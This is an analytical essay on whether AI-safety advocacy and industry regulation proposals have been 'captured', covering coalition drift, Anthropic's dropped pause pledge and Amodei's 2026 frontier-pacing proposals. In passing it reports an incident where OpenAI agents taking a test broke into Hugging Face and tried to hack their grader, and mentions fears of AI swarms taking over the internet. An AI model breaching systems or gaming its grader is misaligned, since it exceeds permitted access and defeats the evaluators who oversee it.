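The dilution claim was at first largely about terminology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for more than a decade, wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quotes him as saying that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk. Yudkowsky guessed that they were broadening every term for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

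Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti nearly the opposite: safety work had always covered a broad range of harms, and Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Nelson and Yudkowsky each thought the other side had changed what safety meant. Albergotti's own history is closer to Yudkowsky's. He writes that for most of the previous decade, a small group used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risks, and people who studied bias or surveillance thought they worked in separate fields. But a public institute can't decide what to fund by working out who used the phrase first.

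Yudkowsky's guess includes a captor and an intention but no action, such as a message in which somebody proposed broadening the term for that purpose. People who scorned extinction risk would have had a motive to broaden the term, but they might also have done so because they thought bias was a safety problem.

More recent versions of the charge often involve no captor. In the 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht predicts "movement capture" if safety advocates try to organize the public. He thinks arguments about loss of control can't attract enough people to form a movement, so organizers will have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These recruits will need a demand to rally around, but the safety policies worth demanding keep changing with the technology. A movement built on a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023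 model, would now have an unworkable demand. Supporters also can't see the risk of extinction fall, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and change tactics when the numbers stop improving. Leicht expects neighbouring causes with simpler demands and visible victories to take over the movement.

This can happen without anyone planning it, so by Carpenter and Moss's definition it would be drift rather than capture, unless one of the partners set out to redirect the movement for its own benefit.

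### A march with two organizers

In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The organizers included PauseAI, which wants to pause development of the most advanced systems, and Pull the Plug, a new group more concerned with existing harms. According to Transformer's report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, while other speakers raised other subjects. One, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers were worried about data centres or artists' livelihoods.

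Some people who joined the march because of extinction risk complained afterwards that general hostility to big technology companies had overshadowed that concern. The organizers were delighted with the march. *One Year of PauseAI UK* calls it a "great success of coalition building" and says the two groups attended in equal numbers.

A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people. PauseAI would have brought about 150 people to this march if half of the 300 came through it, and 75 if only a quarter did. So the number of people marching about extinction probably rose while their share of the crowd fell. The coalition may not have caused the increase, since public concern about AI was growing anyway. But as with news coverage of present harms, an accuser has to choose whether to judge by the number or the share, preferably before the next march takes place.

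### The case for a wider field

Two papers from 2025 argue for a broad definition of AI safety without relying on the politics of protest. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the assumption that working on safety means worrying about extinction. They think this assumption may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

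To find out what safety researchers work on, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. After screening, 383 remained. They sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code.

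The search favoured this result. A search for "robust" finds a great deal of work on messy data, and many of the people who wrote it may never have called themselves safety researchers, although the screening did remove papers that gave no clear need for safe AI. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all the online forums where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. Their review shows that plenty of ordinary engineering can reasonably be called AI safety, but it is much weaker evidence that the field had a broad agenda until somebody narrowed it.

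Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, rely on philosophical argument instead. They define a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Philosophers call the broad concept these researchers take themselves to be using "manifest" and the narrower one that guides their practice "operative".

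Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. The answer has practical effects because a field's boundaries influence who works together, who gets grants and whom politicians consult. They expect that research and governance would reduce harm more effectively if people judged every project on its merits, without first sorting harms into catastrophic and social. They also want researchers who study either kind of harm to join political discussions about safety.

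This is a principled case for widening, but it doesn't settle how the institute should divide its budget, because discrimination audits and loss-of-control tests both count as AI safety under their definition. Someone who judged every project on its merits could still spend nine-tenths of the money on catastrophic risk if they concluded that those projects would prevent far more harm. Kasirzadeh's Tech Policy Press article about the review, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, recommends keeping "low‑probability catastrophes on the radar" while putting measurable risks in the foreground. A reader who thinks catastrophe has a one-in-five chance will reject that order because they disagree that the probability is low, whatever the merits of a broad definition.

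Some people who worry most about extinction want a wider agenda for tactical reasons. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that Congress will pass AI laws and organized constituencies will shape them.

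Surveys give them some support. In the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. *Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence* reports a randomized trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. But the tactic also requires people who get involved because of jobs to later support rules against loss of control, and neither result shows that they would.

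### The case against

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are correct, people will start to doubt the threat from the asteroid. The essay accepts that safety advocates can't avoid politics, since they want treaties and limits on computing power, but it asks them to keep quiet about everything else. It cites climate policy, whose opponents spent decades persuading conservatives that it was part of a left-wing package. Activists who took up every other cause made that easier.

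The essay is aimed mainly at safety advocates who comment on housing or the Middle East, so it applies only indirectly to a coalition about jobs or child safety. One Transformer reader objected to such a coalition directly, arguing that a safety movement that looked like part of a "lefty-activist omnicause" would have no influence on a right-wing administration. Another replied that unemployment caused by AI is a governance problem, not a safety problem, which returns the argument to how "safety" is defined.

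*Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a middle position. It proposes a coalition whose only demand is a ban on superintelligence. The coalition would take no stance on AI art or robotic weapons, so that people who disagree about those could still join. This would broaden its membership but not its demands. People who argue about "broadening" often have only one of these in mind.

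Honest people can disagree about whether a broader campaign would do more to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose a narrow campaign has 100 units of influence and devotes all of them to that risk. A broad campaign that devotes a fifth of its influence to the risk does more to reduce it only if it has more than 500 units. Sherman presumably thinks a coalition could grow that much, because extinction alone attracts so few people. Leicht expects the fifth to shrink as the partners take over, and much of the extra influence to go into laws that don't reduce the risk. He also thinks a badly run movement would damage experts' existing credibility, so the original 100 units might be lost.

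Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh disagree with Leicht about coalition effects. They also put more weight on tractability, since engineers can already measure and reduce many present risks, while Leicht admits that nobody knows much yet about which policies would prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will also consider influence over catastrophic risk the wrong measure. People could sincerely judge all of these questions differently and end up on either side without being paid by a partner, donor or company.

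### What a takeover would look like

If partners had taken over a safety group, its agenda should have changed soon after they gained some influence over it, such as seats on its committee or control of its speaker list, whereas a change of mind should have followed new evidence, such as the Social Change Lab's trial. A group can read a trial and gain a partner in the same month, so timing will sometimes not show which explanation is right.

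What happens to dissenters is often more informative. In a takeover, members who want to keep extinction as the top priority can be expected to lose their posts or their platform, while after an honest change of view they would be outvoted but keep both. People who leave after a takeover should be able to describe pressure from the new partners, not only dislike of them. Departures can have unrelated causes. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, because of a recording in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

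If a group could return to its earlier priorities, that would also be evidence that it had not been captured. One PauseAI organizer hoped that people who joined over copyright or jobs would come to worry about extinction. After about a year of reflection and some copyright campaigns that got little attention, the organizer concluded that extinction should come first in everything the group did. Partners who had captured PauseAI would have had good reason to prevent that conclusion, or at least to keep anyone from acting on it.

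The claim of capture cannot be disproved if an accuser treats a speech about jobs as proof that the partners are in charge and a speech about extinction as proof that they allow a token mention. An accuser who compares a coalition with a movement that talks only about extinction will always find dilution, because coalition partners have other concerns.

### Why safety advocates stayed close to the companies

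The second charge is older. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a 2024 article by Torres, points out that people who feared advanced AI helped start the race to build it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, called advanced AI by far the biggest risk of the century, but he also invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer, suggested that people would think something had gone wrong if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change.

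By the early 2020s, safety advocates were openly discussing whether to turn against the AI companies, and most had decided not to. They reasoned that public shaming would mainly hurt the companies most responsive to it, which would give the lead to less careful rivals or to China. The companies also had well-funded safety teams with access to the newest models. Advocates needed to recruit AI researchers to safety work, and those researchers would resent an attack on their profession. Some advocates were even prepared to accept rules that favoured the largest companies, if those rules slowed everyone down.

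Many people held these reasons before AI companies became as rich as they are now, so the reasons are less likely to be a product of that money. But one of them was that advocates would lose funding and access if they broke with the companies. Someone looking for capture would point to the same dependence, so the reasons people gave at the time can't be used to distinguish principled disagreement from capture.

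### Sellouts and enablers

In November 2025, the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) for Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, responded with one word, "Sellout". *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an article about her from that December, says the job would presumably make Carlsmith a lot of money. It also describes his long public explanation as anguished and quotes him saying that technology like Anthropic's has a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. The salary may have influenced him in other ways, but it hadn't stopped him from saying that.

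Others have accused the whole field. *Have We Already Lost?*, from April 2026, estimates that Anthropic employed more of the field's talent than any other organization in 2024 and a clear majority of it by 2026. This is one writer's impression, but if it is roughly right, most of the people best qualified to judge Anthropic now work there. *What just happened?* (2026) says that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are often less open to new approaches because they want to stay in "networks of power, money, and ideological security". It doesn't call them corrupt, and says it holds them to account because they think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any community of similar size.

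*EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* (2026), which is about funding within effective altruism, defines capture more broadly, as beginning when funding compromises a recipient's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder, "regardless of whether that capacity is currently being exercised". It compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs, and sponsored drug studies do tend to favour the sponsor. An investigator could check for this kind of dependence, for example by asking whether the recipient would survive if the funder left. But a recipient could repeatedly publish damning reports and still count as captured. The definition therefore describes exposure to capture, and anyone alleging more needs evidence of what the funder did.

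When a commenter on LessWrong called safety-minded people at the laboratories "enablers", another replied that most staff there are ordinary, apolitical technologists who enjoy interesting work. That was beside the point, because the first commenter meant people who had joined to work on safety. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 gave a better answer. They said they had thought joining was an extraordinarily good way to help, and that they would quit if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down. Critics could test that promise if the employee showed the list to somebody outside the company.

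### The pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to a Semafor report that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

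Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Critics thought the company had made a promise when it was easy to keep and withdrawn it once that might change. Some in the safety movement had already accused Anthropic of quietly weakening earlier versions, and of lobbying against strict rules in California and New York while claiming to support oversight.

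A company that breaks a promise in order to protect its revenue is serving its own interests, which isn't capture. The capture charge concerns the safety researchers who helped write the new policy or defended it. If they had sincerely come to believe that a company does no good by pausing alone, they weren't captured either, even if that belief suited their employer.

Anthropic's 2026 argument was much the same as one advocates had made before the company adopted the pledge. If its judgement changed, something that happened in between would have to explain the change, such as rivals getting closer or governments failing to act. The timing alone is weak evidence of commercial pressure. Such pressure would lead a company to drop the pledge when it was about to apply, but people also tend to re-examine a rule when it is about to matter. If the chance of Anthropic dropping the pledge when it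 did was 0.6 under commercial pressure and 0.4 under a changed judgement, someone who started out undecided between the two explanations should move only from 50 to 60 per cent in favour of commercial pressure.

Anthropic's response to a rule that bound every developer would be better evidence of its motives. A company that objects only to pausing alone should welcome a law that made all its competitors pause at the same point, while a company protecting its revenue would probably resist that too. The lobbying in California and New York is relevant, but those bills contained many other provisions, and a company can oppose a bill over its details. A proposal that applied the old pledge to every developer would be a clearer test.

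The exception for a significant lead offers another test. If Anthropic were clearly ahead and its safeguards were not good enough, its stated reason for carrying on would no longer apply. If it continued anyway, or decided that the lead was not significant after all, commercial pressure would look like a much more likely explanation. The test works only if someone says beforehand how many months count as significant.

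To test the researchers' views for capture, critics could compare people who hold Anthropic shares or draw its salary with people who know as much and have neither. They could also ask how the same researchers would have reacted if OpenAI had dropped an identical pledge. Anyone who said in 2023 that the pledge made Anthropic an acceptable employer, then said in 2026 that it had never mattered much, should explain the change.

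### Staying and leaving

If companies capture safety researchers, we would expect the researchers' opinions to change after they join, mostly on questions that affect the company's revenue. We would also expect staff who object to a release to lose influence, and researchers who leave to become more critical once they no longer have shares to protect. If researchers join on principle, we would expect their views to be on record before they arrive, and some of them to oppose their employer in public without being punished.

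Former employees will tend to be more critical than current ones whether current employees' views are principled or a product of capture, because people who dislike a company are more likely to leave it. Comparing what the same person said before, during and after the job avoids most of this problem. Agreements that forbid criticism can still distort what people say after they leave, so it helps to know whether the person signed one.

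The charge becomes untestable when the people making it say that researchers who stay have been bought, that those who leave in protest confirm the charge, and that those who leave quietly must have been silenced. The company's defenders can make their own position just as untestable by telling every outside critic that only insiders know enough to judge.

Elmore's verdict on Carlsmith could still be made testable. Carlsmith wrote down his estimate of the danger before he started the job. If Elmore said which of his opinions she expected him to give up, and by when, anyone could check whether he did and whether new evidence gave him a reason to.

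## One proposal, three charges of capture

Anthropic, Carlsmith's new employer, was soon at the centre of a much larger dispute. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. By the end of the month, opponents of regulation, a critic of AI's present uses and a prominent figure on the safety side had each said that the companies' warnings served their own interests. These charges differ, and some evidence that would support one would weaken another.

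### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies now use it to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

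Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Last, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei named METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass.

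On 30 November he turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which the Spanish-language site Diario TI summarizes in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
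- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching safety measures.

He gave no figures for the thresholds. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

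### A wall around the leaders

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI, answered the first essay within a week. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it, and he thought the new proposal was another such attempt. In his reply, which Erick Erickson quotes in a Townhall column, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law, and to stop calling METR independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

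The column explains how regulation could help Anthropic. An audit costs roughly the same for a company of any size, so large companies can absorb a cost that start-ups can't. If a year of audits cost $20 million, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, described the result as "a wall or a moat" in an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Erickson discloses at the end that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote almost all of the column, so the column's factual claims need checking.

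No capture has happened yet, because Carpenter and Moss's definition requires that an interest has already moved policy away from the public interest, and Amodei has only published an outline for a law. Calling the outline a "bid" for capture is therefore a forecast about what such a law would contain. The argument about fixed costs holds only if the law makes small companies pay for audits, and Amodei says it should exempt them. Erickson also thinks that Meta is the competitor with the most to lose, but by his own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford auditors. The threat to Meta would have to come from another part of the law, perhaps a restriction on models that anyone can download and run.

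The complaint about METR is now easier to check. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR's accounts could confirm or refute the funding claim. If it is true, readers have an independent reason to discount a favourable METR report on Anthropic. They would still need evidence that METR had been lenient, and its August investigation of the Hugging Face incident can't provide that because it was about OpenAI.

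Writers on the left have made the charge too, though they want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The *New Republic* filed the article under "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

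*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter post, objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't. That was a fair criticism of the September essay. The November principles answer much of it, since they would let regulators block a model. But the same power would presumably worry Sacks more, because the more a regulator can do, the more a company gains by influencing it.

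### What an honest believer would do

Sacks did say what would convince him. If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Few accusers commit to a test in advance, and he deserves some credit for doing so. But the test does little to distinguish the two explanations. A company that wanted to shut out its rivals would propose its own framework, and so would an executive who believed in the danger, understood the technology and saw that the President had no interest in regulating it. Amodei arguably met the condition in November, but a neutral observer should have changed their mind very little, because he was about as likely to meet it under either explanation.

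The antitrust request has the same weakness. Erickson's column treats it as the strongest evidence for Sacks, since Amodei wants the government to mediate or at least enable talks between competitors about how fast each will move. Without that help, the talks might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. But people who sincerely thought a joint slowdown was necessary would want protection from that law as much as people planning a cartel would.

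Karpf thinks an honest believer would have made more sacrifices. He points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. This counts against Amodei a little. But someone who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally will keep competing while asking for a rule that binds everyone.

The two kinds of executive should be easier to tell apart when a rule would hurt their own company. An honest believer should be willing to accept an equally strict framework written by somebody else, evaluators chosen by somebody else, and provisions that burden Anthropic more than its rivals. An executive who wanted a commercial advantage would look for reasons to refuse all three.

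By this standard, the second essay helps Amodei somewhat. Erickson had complained in his column that the first one omitted product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Amodei's later position that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. In September Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency. In November Amodei named it as a body that could set the thresholds.

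Both changes came after critics publicly asked for them, and a company that only wanted to look sincere might have made them too. They would be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic opposed a bill that left them out, especially one that otherwise gave it what it wanted.

### Present dangers and political will

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" talking about existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that exist today. Her example was AI that armed forces already use to kill people. She thought the change of subject put Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position.

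This is the distraction claim, which can be tested in this case. The report lists hacking by AI systems among the subjects that the companies would like people to forget, yet a hacking incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. He also warned about economic disruption. Shoker's complaint is stronger for weapons and surveillance. The tests that Amodei proposed in November cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Those are mostly threats from criminals, enemies or the AI itself, whereas Shoker is worried about what governments do with AI.

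Still, Congress can pass one law on frontier models and another on military AI. To show displacement, Shoker would need to find a hearing, bill or investigation that was set aside after September. The most damaging form of displacement would be a trade in which Congress passed a frontier safety law and, in return, barred states from making their own laws on surveillance or discrimination. Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic supported such a trade anyway, Shoker's charge would be much more plausible.

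Daniel Kokotajlo criticized the companies from the opposite direction. He left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought AI was advancing faster than companies could control it, and now runs a safety advocacy group. He told the Associated Press that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it to do something good. Some political will did exist. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an engineer whom Kokotajlo had advised, resigned from Anthropic and called for a pause. By Erickson's account his post drew 165 million views, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to create a federal agency for AI.

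Sacks thinks the companies want regulation, and Kokotajlo thinks they are heading off the regulation that would work. Both could be right if the companies want a law that burdens small rivals without slowing the leaders. In other respects the charges conflict. A regulator that blocked Anthropic's own models would be good evidence against Kokotajlo's theory. Sacks's charge wouldn't fit a purely voluntary agreement, because there would be no regulator to capture.

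If Kokotajlo is right, we would expect politicians who were considering a pause or a ban to have settled for pacing, but Representative Greg Casar has not. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on the night of the second essay he repeated his call for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and wrote that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." But Casar had already proposed a bill with Sanders, so he was among the people least likely to be distracted by Amodei's proposal. It would be more informative to ask undecided members of Congress whether the proposal had made them less willing to support a ban.

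Even if it had, Amodei may have acted on principle. He says openly that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. Anyone who believed this would try to turn demands for a ban into demands for something milder. Thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If he said yes, his disagreement with Kokotajlo would be mainly about what other countries would do; if he said no, it would be about how dangerous AI is and how much good it will bring. Critics could then compare his later conduct with his answer.

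### A premise that no evidence could lower

Some accusers allow for none of this. A column on Hot Air, a conservative website, responded to the second essay by telling readers that, however cynical they are, "you are not cynical enough". Taken literally, this means that a reader who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Amodei is acting in bad faith should raise that estimate, and then keep raising it. Nothing Amodei did could lower it, because the instruction doesn't depend on what he does.

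The column does argue that even kind people are self-interested to some degree, so one should ask where their interests lie. This is sensible advice, but it applies equally to the start-ups, investors and columnists who oppose regulation, and readers who follow it learn only where to look for capture.

The column reproduces two posts on X that share a cynical premise but contradict each other about whether Anthropic is ahead or behind. In one, a mock summary of Amodei's essay has him slowing his competitors so that Anthropic can "stay ahead". The other claims that Anthropic has missed its training schedule and wants competitors to wait while it catches up. Readers could take both posts as confirmation of the premise, so it rules out little. The second claim is at least testable, since internal plans from before the delay would show when Anthropic had meant to start training. Amodei says that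 no incident prompted the delay.

The column treats auditors in much the same way. It says the available auditors are separate from Anthropic in law but not in practice, because they belong to the same movement, and that nobody outside a frontier company has the expertise to do the job. If both claims were true, no competent auditors could count as independent, whatever they reported.

Yet the same column contains the most useful allegation in the dispute. It says that draft legislation Anthropic has circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Today's leading models are trained with about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. If the allegation is true, the draft would cover many more companies than Amodei's essay suggests. Anyone with a copy of the draft could quickly check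 the definition.

### Alexander's defence

The essayist Scott Alexander thinks all these theories are clearly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives three reasons: experts without ties to the companies are just as worried as those with them, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he relies on a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

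Alexander says that most of these researchers were academics with no company affiliation, but he reports results only for the whole group. To show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, he would have to give the two groups' answers separately. The survey still supports the weaker claim that many outsiders are worried. Suppose that 80 per cent of respondents had no company ties and that 52 per cent of all respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. The share of outsiders who did so would then be between 40 per cent, if every company researcher did, and 65 per cent, if none did. The companies therefore can't have invented the worry for their own staff to repeat, but outsiders might be considerably less worried than insiders, or more.

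An academic post doesn't guarantee independence either, because companies fund university laboratories and pay some professors. The survey also covered the danger, not Amodei's plan, so a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still consider embedded evaluators a waste of time.

The individuals Alexander mentions may be better evidence than the survey. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, though he risked losing $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. If warning about AI were simply good for business, LeCun should be doing it too.

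Alexander counts Coxon's resignation as evidence of sincerity because Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but Erickson's column treats it as part of a campaign. The column says that an early Anthropic investor's foundation had given Coxon a scholarship, and that the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. But a few donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic risk, so a sincere researcher would probably have such connections too. A message from someone at Anthropic, or from one of its investors, asking Coxon to resign would be better evidence of a campaign.

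Alexander's second argument is his best. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in technology at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race and hoped that organizations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories and eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei could not have formed these views to protect Anthropic, which didn't exist until 2021.

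Amodei writes that slowing AI down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, but by September 2026 he supported it. In Karpf's judgement, Anthropic was by then winning the race, and a company in the lead has more to gain from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Amodei attributes the change to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, both of which happened and could change an honest person's mind. The timing fits both his explanation and a commercial motive, so it doesn't settle which is right. The timing of his other requests fits a commercial motive less well, since he was already asking the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023.

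A plot to advertise a product by saying that it might kill everyone would be risky, but a plot to obtain a rule that costs competitors more than oneself is not obviously foolish. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Stigler had answered him half a century earlier. Stigler thought that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, so the regulation they seek need not bankrupt them. If Anthropic had such a plan, it was not going well by December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside the company as chilly.

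### Sincere people and convenient rules

Alexander's evidence is mostly about whether people mean what they say. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle proposed the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which explains why sincerity doesn't rule out capture. The Baptists were sincere and gave politicians a respectable reason to close liquor shops on Sundays, but the law still enriched the bootleggers because people kept drinking.

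The details of a law often show who influenced it. In 1977 the US Congress changed the Clean Air Act so that, in effect, new coal-fired power stations had to install equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Mining interests in the eastern states, where much of the coal is high in sulphur, wanted power stations to have no reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A simple limit on emissions could have served the environmentalists as well or better, so their goal alone doesn't explain the equipment requirement.

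The two groups in Yandle's story are separate, but at Anthropic they may be colleagues. Amodei can believe his essays while the company's lawyers and lobbyists, who may also believe them, choose definitions that happen to suit their employer. He can even do both himself. The alleged threshold of 10^25 would fit this pattern if it burdened smaller rivals, but Anthropic might also have carelessly borrowed the European Union's figure. Emails about why Anthropic chose it would help show which explanation is right.

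Yandle's theory can be misused, because nearly every policy benefits somebody and an accuser can almost always find a bootlegger. The theory supports a charge of capture only when a provision serves the company and does little or nothing for the purpose its sincere supporters have in mind.

### What the text of a bill could settle

Much of this dispute is about provisions that nobody outside the negotiations has seen. Once Congress has a bill that Anthropic supports, people who disagree about Amodei's motives can read the same clauses.

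| Provision | Version that would support the charge | Version that would weaken it | Amodei's stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | A low threshold with no exemption for small developers | Only the most advanced developers | Frontier companies, with thresholds left to an agency |
| Evaluators | Companies choose, pay and dismiss them | A public body does | Government staff or licensed private organizations |
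| Waiting period | It protects the leader's advantage | It costs the leader most | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Antitrust | Companies may agree privately on release dates | They may discuss only safety, with officials present | Government should mediate or enable talks |
| Liability | Compliance protects companies from lawsuits | It doesn't | It shouldn't |
| State laws | Congress overrides them | States may go further | States may go further in most areas |

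The waiting period would apply to a significantly more capable model, so a bill has to specify which model it is compared with. If the comparison is with the same company's previous model, every company must wait after each large improvement, including those trying to catch up, and the leader keeps its place. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has, only the leading company has to wait, and its rivals can close the gap. If Anthropic is in the lead when Congress writes the bill and argues for the second definition, Sacks would have difficulty explaining that position as an attempt at capture.

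The rule would also be hard to enforce from outside. The New Indian Express contrasts it with treaties limiting missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training its own successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. People inside the company would have to do the checking, so it matters who appoints them. Anthropic has already hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to The American Conservative. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Thezvi adds that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

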